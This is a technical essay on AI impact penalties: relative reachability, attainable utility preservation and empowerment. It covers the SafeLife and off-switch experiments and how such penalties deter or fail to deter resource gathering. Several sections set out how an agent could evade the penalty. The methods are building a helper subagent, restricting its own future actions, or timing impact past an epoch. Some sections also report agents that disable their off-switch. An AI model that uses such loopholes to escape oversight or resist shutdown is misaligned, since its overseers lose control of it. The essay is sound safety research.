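Relative reachability replaced a cruder measure, which depended only on how easily the agent could return to the baseline state. Under that measure, every irreversible action gets the maximum penalty of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. In one test, the agent had to push a box aside to reach its goal and could not fully restore the starting position whichever way it pushed. The cruder measure therefore did not penalize pushing the box into a corner more than pushing it elsewhere. Relative reachability and attainable utility penalized the corner more, because a box stuck there rules out more future states.

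The way one counts states affects how strongly relative reachability responds to the amount of damage. Suppose the agent can break vases but not mend them, and ignore discounting. Each vase can be intact or broken, so breaking the first puts half of all arrangements out of reach, and breaking k vases puts a share of 1 − 1/2ᵏ out of reach. The first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, but the eleventh to the hundredth together add only about 0.001. An attainable-utility penalty with a separate reward function for each vase would count every vase equally. Exact relative reachability also requires comparing all pairs of states, or 100 million pairs for 10,000 states, while an attainable-utility penalty needs one Q-function per auxiliary reward.

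### The SafeLife experiments

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) is the largest published test of the original idea. It used SafeLife, a set of randomly generated game levels by Wainwright and Eckersley based on Conway's Game of Life. An empty cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. A small disturbance can therefore spread a long way. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. It earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Green patterns don't affect its reward, and the side-effect score measures how far the final green cells differ from what they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4 to this score.

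These levels have billions of possible states, too many for a table of random rewards. Turner and colleagues instead had the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each view of the level into a single number. That number was the only auxiliary reward. They also dropped the scaling term. The agent spent a million steps learning Q-values for this reward and then 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm, PPO, with no penalty.

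| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near a random source of new cells | 39% | 111% |

On the third task, the AUP agent was also slower, taking about 780 steps per episode against 472. A simpler agent, penalized for any difference from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP on the second and third tasks but earned less reward. On the fourth task, where cells change by themselves, this simpler agent usually earned no reward.

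A penalty cannot improve the task reward of an agent that already behaves optimally, so the higher rewards must come from better learning. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agent towards useful behaviour. Four or eight auxiliary functions did worse than one, although they had expected more to help, as in the small grid worlds. At λ = 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

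The paper attributes the success of a single auxiliary reward to the fact that destroying patterns reduces attainable utility for most reward functions at once. A control experiment gives some reason to doubt this. With a random function of a blurred view in place of the trained network, side effects fell by 48% on the fourth task but only slightly on the others. The trained network computed the reward by compressing what the agent saw, so the reward may have carried useful information about the patterns. The main tests also used the same levels as training, although in a separate sweep the penalized agents caused fewer side effects than PPO even when every episode used a new level. The side-effect score measures damage to green cells, so these results do not show whether the penalty limits what an agent acquires.

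### Later versions

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper replaced the penalty with a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks. The agent imagines a second agent that has done nothing so far, and both head for a randomly chosen goal state. The reward is γ to the power of the slower agent's number of steps. If the idle agent needs five steps, needing only three adds nothing to the reward, but needing seven lowers it. In deterministic worlds, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline. An exact version avoided interference and side effects in every small world where it could be computed. A neural-network version was less reliable. In a puzzle with three boxes, it caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

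Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), later gave side-effect avoidance a more formal basis by modeling it as a game. In this game, a human tells the agent its true objective only after a delay, so the agent should act well on average across the plausible objectives. Turner acknowledges in the thesis that he has no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking. In the AXRP interview, he had already lowered his hopes for impact penalties on advanced AI. He expected competition to push designers to allow too much impact, even if they could control the amount.

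Recent papers mostly borrow parts of the method. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalises only losses. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts AUP to agents that cannot observe the whole state by comparing expected auxiliary scores before and after an action. The AUP term ranks fourth of five objectives, below deference to humans, keeping the off-switch working and honesty, and above the task itself. Nayebi proves theorems but does not train any agents.

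Choosing λ has remained difficult. Turner and colleagues had suggested starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of good values may be so narrow that one step takes the agent from doing nothing to doing damage. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ while the agent is running:

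new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target).

With a target of 5% and a step size η of 0.1, a bad outcome (loss 1) raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one (loss 0) lowers it by 0.005. λ therefore holds steady when one outcome in twenty is bad. In tests on language-model agents that repair software and play text games, the rate of bad outcomes stayed close to the target.

Their penalty has the same form as AUP's, but it replaces the auxiliary Q-values with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller language models. It therefore does not necessarily measure what the agent could do. An agent that acquires a password receives a penalty only if at least one overseer scores that action differently from the default action.

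## When the penalty deters resource gathering and when it does not

AUP can stop an agent from disabling its off-switch because doing so changes nearly all of its attainable utilities. Gaining money, tools or access usually changes them less, and sometimes hardly at all, so the penalty is less likely to deter it.

### The 2018 claim

Turner first presented AUP in a 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. He wrote that AUP seemed to take "major steps" towards neutralising three of the drives that Omohundro had predicted for capable machines: to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources.

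Turner argues that, compared with doing nothing, an action can either use up options or add to them. An agent that turns a planet into paperclips uses up energy it could have spent on something else, so its attainable utility falls for most other goals. An agent that devises a powerful, widely applicable algorithm could do better at most goals, so its attainable utility rises. An absolute penalty applies to both changes. Making a single paperclip incurs only a small penalty, because the agent can still do almost everything it could do before.

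Turner backs this up with a theorem. If an action changes how well the agent could do at its own goal, it also changes how well the agent could do at some other goal. Goals here are scores for whole histories of actions and observations, so an action that makes some high-scoring histories easier to bring about also helps with any other goal that scores those histories highly. Every useful action therefore gets some penalty if the penalty covers all the goals a computer could evaluate. But the theorem guarantees a change for only one other goal, which could be almost identical to the agent's own. It doesn't establish how large the penalty must be, and an agent that tracks 30 random reward functions may not be tracking the one that changes.

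The post supports some of its three claims better than others. For self-protection, Turner proves that the agent accepts shutdown if the scaled penalty for preventing it exceeds the utility the agent would gain by staying on. For self-improvement, he conjectures that the penalty would be steep, and lists the lack of a formal treatment as one of the proposal's flaws. For resource gathering, he offers no separate theorem and relies on the general argument about options.

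The penalty also applies only to changes, not to what the agent already has. Turner imagines an agent with a solar system's worth of computing hardware. Its penalties would be roughly the same as without the hardware, but it might make several times as many paperclips because it could use its permitted impact more efficiently. An absolute penalty gives such an agent a reason to keep its hardware, since giving it away would lower its attainable utilities.

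### Gains and losses

Suppose a workshop robot has two auxiliary tasks. The table shows how much the attainable utility for each task changes compared with doing nothing, and the penalty under three rules. The absolute penalty is always the sum of the other two penalties.

| Action | Change, task 1 | Change, task 2 | Absolute | Decrease-only | Increase-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a tool | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
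| Use up a spare part | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Swap one tool for another | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Disable the off-switch just before shutdown | +0.9 | +0.8 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 |

Under a decrease-only penalty, the robot can pick up any number of tools without being penalized. If the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, gathering can even help it avoid the penalty, because a robot that first acquires an extra spare part can then use one up without falling below the baseline. Relative reachability is usually decrease-only too, and Turner objects in his post that it doesn't seem to impede instrumental convergence.

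Penalising gains can also hinder desirable changes more than a decrease-only penalty does, as Krakovna and colleagues point out. A robot that repairs a machine raises its attainable utility for every auxiliary task that uses the machine, so it may be penalised as much as a robot that hoards tools.

Lindner and colleagues give a more general example of this problem. An AI system that runs a chemical plant and has to limit the mass of waste it releases may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste. Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't help, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one still allows the toxic process. Similarly, AUP penalises borrowing a tool and stealing one equally if both have the same effect on the Q-values. The designer could choose auxiliary functions that reflect the difference, but would then have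 to specify much of what the method was supposed to leave unspecified.

### The off-switch experiments

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues compared absolute and decrease-only penalties in a grid world called Correction. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, but it shuts down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch. It cannot reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is to leave the switch alone and fail the task.

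They compared seven agents in this world and four others. The AUP agents used 30 random auxiliary functions and a penalty weight λ of 0.67. All the agents except the ordinary learner and the model-free AUP agent could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model. "Pass" means the agent achieved the best outcome.

| Agent | Keep a crate out of the corner | Avoid a person | Accept shutdown | Rescue a vase and leave it safe | Let a pallet reach a person |
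|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Decrease-only AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Model-free AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Ordinary learner | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

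Decrease-only AUP differs from full AUP only in ignoring gains, and an agent using it disables the off-switch. An agent using relative reachability also disables the off-switch. Neither agent is penalized for staying on, because staying on does not lower any of the values it tracks.

Model-free AUP penalises gains, but it compares each action with doing nothing for only one step, and an agent that does nothing on the first step can still disable the switch on the second. Turner and colleagues calculate the effect for an auxiliary function that pays 1 for each step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − γ), and waiting one step is worth γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.996 the values are 250 and 249, so the penalty is 1 instead of the 250 that a comparison with shutdown would give. Turner and colleagues explain the starting-state version the same way. The agent starts out running,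 with time to reach the switch, so an agent that keeps running looks almost unchanged.

Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar test, using the inaction baseline. Agents with a decrease-only penalty disabled the switch, while agents with an absolute penalty, which also counts gains, did not. This happened whether the penalty measured attainable utility or relative reachability, which is good evidence that counting gains mattered more here than the quantity measured. The pattern did not hold in another grid world, where interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

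The two sets of experiments gave different results for the starting-state baseline. With that baseline, the agents in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments left the switch alone, which the researchers suggest is probably because disabling it is irreversible. The penalty's weight may also explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty and kept the one that performed best. Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent disabled the switch at the weight they used, λ = 0.67, but left it alone when λ was above 1.

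These experiments test survival. Neither they nor the later SafeLife experiments by Turner and colleagues gave an agent money, tools or access to accumulate, so none of them tested hoarding. To test acquisition directly, researchers would offer an agent tools that help with many tasks, vary how many tools its own task requires, and count how many extra tools the agent takes. The agent would also have to complete its task, unlike in the off-switch test, which an agent can pass by doing nothing.

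### Resources that stay within reach

The off-switch result may not carry over to tools. An agent that waits to disable its off-switch soon loses the chance, but a tool on a shelf is usually still there later, so the Q-value of doing nothing already includes the value of fetching the tool on the next step.

Suppose an agent is next to a tool, and one auxiliary task pays 1 nine moves after the agent picks it up. AUP with a nine-step rollout compares two options: the agent picks up the tool and then waits, or it waits the whole time. At the end of the rollout, the agent needs nine more moves if it has the tool and ten if it doesn't, so at γ = 0.996 its attainable utility is 0.968 with the tool and 0.965 without it. The change is only 0.004, even though the task is impossible without the tool. If someone else would have taken the tool in the meantime, the attainable utility without it would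 be zero, and the change would be 0.968, or 250 times as large.

AUP therefore deters an agent most strongly from taking resources that it would otherwise lose to somebody else. This kind of gathering may matter most, because it leaves less for others. But if an agent could use a password or empty an unguarded account whenever it liked, its attainable utilities already include most of the benefit, so the penalty for doing so is small.

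### When the task reward covers the penalty

Even a large penalty can fail to deter an agent from gathering a resource. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent is penalized once, while the resource can raise its task reward at every later step. Suppose a tool raises the total of the auxiliary Q-values by half. At λ = 0.67, the penalty for taking it is 0.34. If the tool adds 0.01 to the task reward at every step from the next one on, it is worth 2.49 at γ = 0.996, so the agent takes it. Deterring the agent would require a λ of about 5, but in Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, any λ above 1 kept the agent from finishing its task.

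With the inaction baseline, the penalty would apply at every step while the agent kept the tool. A deduction of 0.34 per step adds up to about 84, far more than the tool is worth. But this baseline also encourages offsetting, so the agent might undo useful work along with the acquisition.

Turner's 2018 version instead limited the task's utility to between 0 and 1 and divided every penalty by a budget times the impact of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip. The agent would never choose an action whose scaled penalty exceeded 1, the task's maximum utility. Past penalties also counted against any plan that involved further action, so the agent could not keep getting a fresh budget. Splitting a large acquisition into small ones would not lower the total penalty, because the absolute changes in attainable utility at each step add up to at least the absolute change overall.

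These safeguards depend on the budget. Turner proposed starting with a very small one and increasing it until the agent became useful, but acknowledged that nobody would know what new plans an increase allowed until they tried it. He also accepted the criticism that people might be tempted to keep raising the budget.

### Gains that inaction would also bring

The penalty does not apply to a gain that the agent would also receive by doing nothing. This is reasonable if someone delivers a tool the agent never asked for, but less reasonable if the agent arranged the delivery.

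Suppose an agent starts a program that buys one share a day. With a nine-day rollout, the penalty for starting the program includes the first nine purchases. Later penalties leave out the purchases that follow, because the program would keep running even if the agent did nothing. Averaging over the whole rollout, as Krakovna and colleagues do, would count those later purchases in advance, but only if the agent's model predicts them correctly.

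The 2018 version had a similar problem because it measured penalties within a long period called an epoch. An agent could delay its impact until the epoch was over, or take early steps to reduce the penalty for a later action. Turner suggested also penalising any action that did not make the agent's own goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Such tactics should fail this test because they reduce the penalty without advancing the task. He conceded that the test might be too strict. He also conceded that an agent whose actions were as broad as "go to the store and buy food" could hide such a tactic inside a useful action.

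### Helpers that gather for the agent

An agent can also have a helper gather resources. AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve, so the helper's resources count only if the agent could use them. In 2018 Turner expected AUP to penalize an agent about as much for creating a powerful successor as for becoming powerful itself. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong constructed a counterexample in a post titled *Appendix*.

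In Armstrong's example, a robot has to get to a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the wall contain teleporters, and a robot that enters one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for standing on a red button, which the robot cannot reach without teleporting. With γ = 0.9, the robot's attainable utility is 0.81 when it is one move from a teleporter, 0.73 at two moves and 0.66 at three. Up to this point, a large absolute penalty works as intended, making the robot zigzag down the corridor so that it always stays two moves from the nearest teleporter.

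Now suppose the robot can build a helper robot from nearby materials. It stays two moves from a teleporter as it builds, and its quickest way to the red button is still to go there itself, so its attainable utility doesn't change. Once the helper is ready, the builder does nothing more and incurs no penalty. The helper walks into a teleporter and appears on the blue button. The builder gains from this if walking to the blue button would take at least three turns longer than building the helper.

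The example assumes that the builder earns its reward when any robot is on the blue button. Armstrong answered that if the builder had to be there in person, the helper could disable it enough to keep its measured ability constant, then carry it there. In the discussion below the post, Turner noted that the builder has to be able to program the helper however it likes, but he accepted the argument and called the problem "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement".

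In February 2020 Armstrong followed this with *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, which examines how well different penalties withstand the trick. With the stepwise baseline, the builder can program the helper to do nothing for two turns and then do anything. The penalty measures only what would happen if the builder immediately headed for the red button, which a helper that waits two turns cannot affect. Rollouts in which the builder does nothing make evasion harder because the real builder is also doing nothing, so the helper cannot behave differently in the simulation than in reality.

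With the inaction baseline, the size of the penalty depends on how much control the builder keeps over the helper. If the helper would go to the red button on the builder's order, the helper's position increases the builder's attainable utility. To avoid a penalty on gains, the builder must give up that control. A penalty on losses is harder to avoid, because a builder that gives its only legs to a helper loses ability unless the helper still follows its orders. An absolute penalty covers both gains and losses, so the builder has to balance the two. Armstrong compares this to someone who keeps little cash but carries a bank card.

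An agent can lower the penalty without a second robot by restricting its own future actions, because the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future. In one of Armstrong's examples, a robot prevents itself from turning and can then walk straight past the red button without becoming more able to step onto it. An agent could similarly put money into a fund that can pay only for its own task. The fund could then grow to any size without changing the auxiliary attainable utilities.

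Armstrong worked these examples out by hand, so they show that the loophole exists but not how easily a trained agent would find it. With more auxiliary functions, the agent would have more values to keep level. But as Armstrong points out, the arrangement only has to reduce the penalty, not eliminate it.

### Penalising gains at the agent's own task

A fund that can pay only for the agent's own task still makes the agent better at that task. In 2020 Turner proposed a version of AUP that measures this directly. It replaces the auxiliary functions with the task reward R and penalises only gains:

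R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × max(E[V(s′) after a] − E[V(s′) after ∅], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅)).

V and Q are the optimal values for the agent's own task, and s′ is the next state. The penalty does not count the current step's reward, so the agent can collect reward freely as long as doing so does not improve its prospects for future reward. The denominator is how much the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step. If doing nothing is optimal, the denominator is zero and the agent does nothing.

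Turner reasoned that agents gather power because it makes them better at achieving their own goals, so designers should penalise exactly that improvement. He chose the denominator because he thought small gains near the top of the scale could matter most. An agent might raise its attainable utility from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers, but going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power from people.

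However, the denominator also makes the penalty insensitive to the size of a gain. Suppose the best available move gives no immediate reward and raises the value of the next state from 0.8 to 0.9. The gain is 0.1 and the denominator is 0.1γ, so the penalty is λ/γ, or about λ when γ is close to 1. If the move raised the value from 0.80 to 0.81 instead, the gain and the denominator would both be a tenth as large, and the penalty would be the same. Each optimal preparatory move therefore incurs a penalty of about λ, whether the agent is taking over a factory or walking across a room. A task that gives a reward of 1 after eight such moves stops being worthwhile at a λ of roughly 0.125.

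Turner tested this version in the off-switch world. The agent disabled its switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, whereas the model-free version with random auxiliary functions did so at any λ up to 1. Turner explained that the penalty came from following the best policy for the task on the way to the goal, so the result doesn't show that the agent could distinguish disabling a switch from ordinary work. Critics made a related objection about an agent told to put a strawberry on a plate. They wanted evidence that some λ would make it do this without taking over the world, rather than every λ making it either take over or do nothing.

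The formula has other weaknesses. When a very good option is available, the penalty for lesser gains is small. If the best move would improve the agent's prospects by 10, the penalty for a move that improves them by 1 is only about a tenth of λ. An agent might therefore arrange to have such an option available while it gathers resources by other means. The formula also no longer serves AUP's original purpose, because it does not penalize breaking a vase that has no bearing on the task. And since it does not penalize reward for the current step, it is safe only if an agent that pursues immediate reward is safe.

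The agent can also use Armstrong's helper to evade this version of the penalty. The agent programs the helper to hold the agent back for one turn before starting the task if the helper is finished on time, but to start at once if it is finished a turn late. Continuing to build then has the same expected value as pausing for a turn, so the agent never appears to gain from building. Once the helper exists, the agent does nothing and incurs no further penalty.

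Turner agreed that the underlying problem was an agent's ability to restrict its own future actions, and thought it somewhat more likely than not that this problem had no clean solution. He said he did not consider the formula safe for a highly capable AI system, and valued AUP more for clarifying what impact is. He later added a note to both the 2018 and 2020 posts, giving the same warning he gave about the POWER results, that a trained agent need not be maximising its reward function. If that is right, even a formula without loopholes would not guarantee that a trained agent avoids gathering power.

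### Setting the strength of the penalty

All these versions require a value for λ, and the right value depends on the environment. Lindner and colleagues describe why λ is hard to choose in worlds where small disturbances grow. Almost any action, even an ordinary movement, leads to a very different future from doing nothing, so a λ low enough to let the agent move may be too low to prevent serious damage. Better prediction makes the problem worse, because the agent can foresee more of the consequences of each movement. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a large penalty could instead prompt the agent to ask a person for feedback. The agent would then have to ask before acquiring something unusual.

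Overman and Bayati support their rule, which raises λ after bad outcomes and lowers it after harmless ones, with a guarantee. An action that is worth g more than the default and has a penalty p is no better than the default once λ reaches g/p. The largest such ratio, over all situations and actions, is the threshold above which the agent always chooses the default. They prove that, after T steps,

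average loss ≤ target + [(threshold − starting λ)/η + 1]/T,

where η is the step size. With a threshold of 0.8, a starting λ of zero and η = 0.1, the average can exceed the target by at most 9 percentage points after 100 steps and 0.9 points after 1,000. The proof makes no assumption about how situations arise, so the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses them.

They compared this rule with ordinary AUP in a grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without harming animals, which are numerous in summer and scarce in winter. With λ fixed at 0.2, the agent harmed animals on 22.5% of steps and earned a total reward of 62. With the adjustable λ, it harmed them on 22.9% of steps and earned 70. The standard deviation of the harm rate between runs was 1.3 percentage points with the fixed λ and 0.1 with the adjustable one. In a winter example, the agent with the fixed λ waited for up to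 33 steps in a row and visited 19 cells, while the agent with the adjustable λ visited 36. The agent with the adjustable λ did more harm in winter and less in summer.

Language-model agents performed worse when bad outcomes were kept near the target. On 300 software repairs, some of which contained deliberately inserted security flaws, the system made flawed repairs in 5.0% of cases with a target of 5%. It fixed 14.3% of the problems, compared with 12.0% if it always chose the cautious default. Without a penalty, it fixed 29.0%, but 55.0% of its repairs were flawed. In a text game with a 5% target, violations occurred on 6.2% of steps. Overman and Bayati think 100 steps were too few to reach the target.

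These experiments counted harm to animals, security flaws, and ethical violations such as deception and stealing as losses. Gathering resources counted only if it involved one of these. When it does not count, the rule weakens the penalty while the agent gathers. In the text-game runs with a 5% target, the highest λ averaged 0.82, and 164 harmless steps would reduce it to zero.

A designer could count unnecessary acquisition as a loss, but somebody would have to notice it. Overman and Bayati warn that their method controls a long-run average and is less suited to rare catastrophes, which could include a single large seizure of resources. The proof also assumes that every action other than the default has a penalty above zero. If an agent uses one of Armstrong's helpers to reduce the penalty p to zero, the ratio g/p has no finite value, and no λ is high enough to deter the agent.

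## Situations that the two measures score differently

We can score the same changes with empowerment and with attainable utility in a world small enough to work out by hand. This lets us compare what the two measure separately from whether the reward adds or subtracts it.

### Keys, levers and slamming doors

An agent stands in a hallway and will stay forever in whichever room it enters. The doors to rooms A and B are open, so doing nothing this turn leaves it with two possible outcomes. It could instead take a key that also opens C and D, pull a lever that locks A and B and opens C and D, or shut one of the open doors. Each of these options is available only this turn, because otherwise the agent could wait and keep most of the option's value.

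If the horizon is long enough and the agent can tell the rooms apart, its empowerment is log₂ of the number of rooms it can enter. The key raises this from 1 bit to 2, the lever leaves it at 1, and a slammed door reduces it to 0.

Attainable utility depends on the reward in each room, drawn here independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With the discount factor γ near 1 and values normalised as in POWER, the attainable utility is the reward in the best available room. Suppose one auxiliary reward function gives A 0.3, B 0.7, C 0.9 and D 0.2. Doing nothing leaves the attainable utility at 0.7, and either the key or the lever raises it to 0.9. The attainable utility falls to 0.3 if door B slams, but stays at 0.7 if door A slams.

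Other reward functions give other changes, and the average penalty follows from the earlier result that the best of k rooms is worth k/(k + 1) on average. The key adds 4/5 − 2/3 = 2/15, and a slammed door removes 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. The lever takes one more step, because it helps some reward functions and hurts others. If x is the best reward in the old rooms and y the best in the new ones, then

|x − y| = 2 max(x, y) − x − y.

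The larger of x and y is the best of all four rooms, so the average is 2 × 4/5 − 2/3 − 2/3 = 4/15. The same identity also applies to a lever that swaps only one room.

| Action | Change in empowerment | Average absolute penalty | Average decrease-only penalty | Reward functions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key (2 rooms become 4) | +1 bit | 2/15 = 0.133 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Swap both rooms for new ones | 0 | 4/15 = 0.267 | 2/15 = 0.133 | All |
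| Swap one room for a new one | 0 | 1/6 = 0.167 | 1/12 = 0.083 | 2/3 |
| Let one door slam | −1 bit | 1/6 = 0.167 | 1/6 = 0.167 | 1/2 |

Dividing the absolute penalties by AUP's scale, which averages 2/3 here, gives 0.20 for the key, 0.40 for the full swap and 0.25 for the slammed door, and leaves their ranking unchanged.

Both quantities rise when the agent takes the key. An empowerment bonus rewards this and an absolute penalty discourages it, so the two scores differ in sign. For the full swap, the measures would disagree even if both were penalties. Penalising absolute changes in empowerment would deduct the same amount for taking the key and slamming the door, and nothing for the full swap, which AUP penalises most.

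The swap doesn't change POWER either, because attainable utility averaged over reward functions is 2/3 both before and after. AUP registers the swap because it takes the absolute change for each reward function before averaging, so gains under some functions cannot cancel losses under others.

### How the scores change as options grow

Suppose the agent starts with n rooms and the key doubles them. Empowerment always rises by log₂ 2n − log₂ n = 1 bit. The average penalty is

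2n/(2n + 1) − n/(n + 1) = n/((n + 1)(2n + 1)),

which is close to 1/(2n) when n is large. At n = 100 it is about 0.005. Half of all reward functions still find their best room among the new ones, just as they did at n = 2, but that room is only slightly better than the best old one. After scaling, the penalty is exactly 1/(2n + 1).

Because these are all gains, the penalties for successive acquisitions add up to the total rise in attainable utility. An agent that starts with two rooms and acquires every other room in the world therefore incurs a total average penalty of less than 1/3 before scaling. Each doubling of the number of rooms earns the same empowerment bonus, while AUP's penalty for it shrinks almost to zero. In this model, AUP restrains an agent that already has many options much less than the small example suggests.

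The vanishing penalty depends on the rewards having an upper limit. If they follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has no upper limit, the best of n rooms is worth 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n on average. Doubling the number of rooms then adds 1/(n + 1) + … + 1/(2n), which approaches ln 2 ≈ 0.69 as n grows. Empowerment rises by one bit, or about 0.69 nats, so with these rewards the average gain in attainable utility nearly matches the gain in empowerment.

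The auxiliary functions could instead be one per room, each giving 1 in that room and 0 elsewhere. Doubling the number of rooms the agent can reach from n to 2n then makes n more functions attainable, so the average penalty grows with n. The last column assumes a world of 1,000 rooms.

| Rooms before doubling | Change in empowerment | Penalty, uniform rewards | Penalty, exponential rewards | Penalty, one function per room |
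|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 bit | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.001 |
| 2 | +1 bit | 0.133 | 0.583 | 0.002 |
| 10 | +1 bit | 0.043 | 0.669 | 0.010 |
| 100 | +1 bit | 0.005 | 0.691 | 0.100 |

Scaling makes the last column exactly 1 in every row, because the number of functions attainable before also equals n. With exponential rewards, the scaled value falls slowly, from 0.50 at one room to 0.13 at 100.

Experiments have used both kinds of reward function. In its grid worlds, Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* used functions that each reward a single board state, and *Conservative Agency*, by Turner and colleagues, switched to uniform random rewards. The calculation suggests that random rewards do less to deter an agent with many options, though neither paper's experiments gave the agents anything to accumulate.

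The other assumptions matter too. If rewards depend on features that many rooms share, a new room adds little unless its features are new. If the new rooms are further away, a lower γ reduces their value. And if the agent could still take the key next turn, the penalty for taking it now would be close to zero however many rooms it opened.

### Control that sometimes fails

Suppose an agent can choose between two rooms, but a faulty door sends it into the wrong one 10% of the time. As with the two lamps, empowerment falls from 1 bit without noise to 0.531 bits.

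The agent gets the better room nine times in ten and the worse one otherwise. The better room is worth 2/3 on average and the worse one 1/3, so the agent's average attainable utility is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.633. An agent with no control enters a random room and gets 0.5 on average. Control therefore adds 0.133 with the faulty mechanism and 0.167 with a perfect one, so the agent with the faulty mechanism keeps 80% of the gain.

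An error rate of ε leaves a fraction 1 − 2ε of the gain for every reward function that prefers one room to the other. It leaves a fraction 1 − H(ε) of the empowerment, where H(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε.

| Error rate | Empowerment kept | Gain in attainable utility kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 98% |
| 10% | 53% | 80% |
| 25% | 19% | 50% |
| 40% | 3% | 20% |
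| 50% | 0% | 0% |

Empowerment measures how well the agent's actions can be inferred from the outcome, and even a few errors make that inference much harder. For an agent pursuing a reward, each error reduces the reward by the same amount, however many other errors there are.

This difference affects how much each improvement in reliability counts. Reducing the error rate from 50% to 40% and reducing it from 10% to zero both change attainable utility by 0.033 on average, so AUP penalises them equally before scaling. Empowerment rises by 0.03 bits in the first case and 0.47 bits in the second. An empowerment bonus therefore rewards perfecting a nearly reliable tool about sixteen times as much as gaining slight control over something the agent previously could not influence.

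### A million houses and a notebook

Amodei and colleagues argue that empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its environment more than how much the agent affects it. In their first example, a button cuts the electricity to a million houses. The agent can only press it or leave it alone, so the button adds at most 1 bit of empowerment. A lamp switch also adds 1 bit, and separate switches for two lamps add 2.

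Attainable utility with random rewards over states has the same problem. If the agent would otherwise face one outcome, gaining access to the button gives it two, and attainable utility rises by an average of 1/6. Gaining access to a lamp switch raises it by the same amount. A random reward function assigns unrelated numbers to different states, so a million dark houses count as no bigger a change than one dark lamp. If the agent already had 100 outcomes, access to the button would double them but raise attainable utility by only 0.005.

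Designers can fix this by choosing a different auxiliary function, such as the share of houses that have electricity. If pressing the button permanently cuts the power to every house, attainable utility falls from 1 to 0, whereas cutting off a single house reduces it by a millionth. No choice of sensors can make empowerment distinguish these cases, because the agent still has only two actions. Attainable utility therefore has an advantage here, but only if the designers have thought of houses or electricity.

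The function still wouldn't deter an agent from acquiring the button. The agent could already keep the lights on without it, so attainable utility is 1 before and after. For a function that rewards dark houses, access to the button would raise attainable utility from 0 to 1, so the acquisition would be penalized. An auxiliary set containing only functions that reward things people want can therefore protect against the damage while leaving the agent free to gather the means of causing it.

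In Amodei and colleagues' second example, by contrast, a bystander writes down everything the agent does. This has little impact but gives the agent maximum empowerment, because every sequence of actions leaves a different record. On the open floor, where five steps can end in any of 61 cells, the record raises empowerment from 5.93 to 11.61 bits.

Attainable utility also counts the notebook when the rewards are random over states. If an agent has two actions with no other effect, a bystander who writes down which one it takes turns one outcome into two and raises attainable utility by 1/6. Under both measures, the notebook gets the same score as the button for a million houses. On the open floor, if the agent had to remain where it ended up, the notebook would add only 0.016, because the best of 61 random rewards is already close to 1.

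Whether the notebook counts towards empowerment depends on the definition. Amodei and colleagues count the agent's effect on the state of the world, including notes it never sees. The original definition counts only effects that reach the agent's sensors. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) states that only information that is "both actionable and perceivable" contributes. Hiding the notebook from the agent therefore solves the problem under the original definition. For attainable utility, the solution is to leave the notebook out of the auxiliary rewards.

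But the same restriction can also leave out effects on the houses. If the agent's sensors cover only its own room, a distant power cut adds nothing to its empowerment. An AUP penalty also leaves out the power cut when its auxiliary rewards depend only on what the agent observes.

### When a vase replaces the sushi

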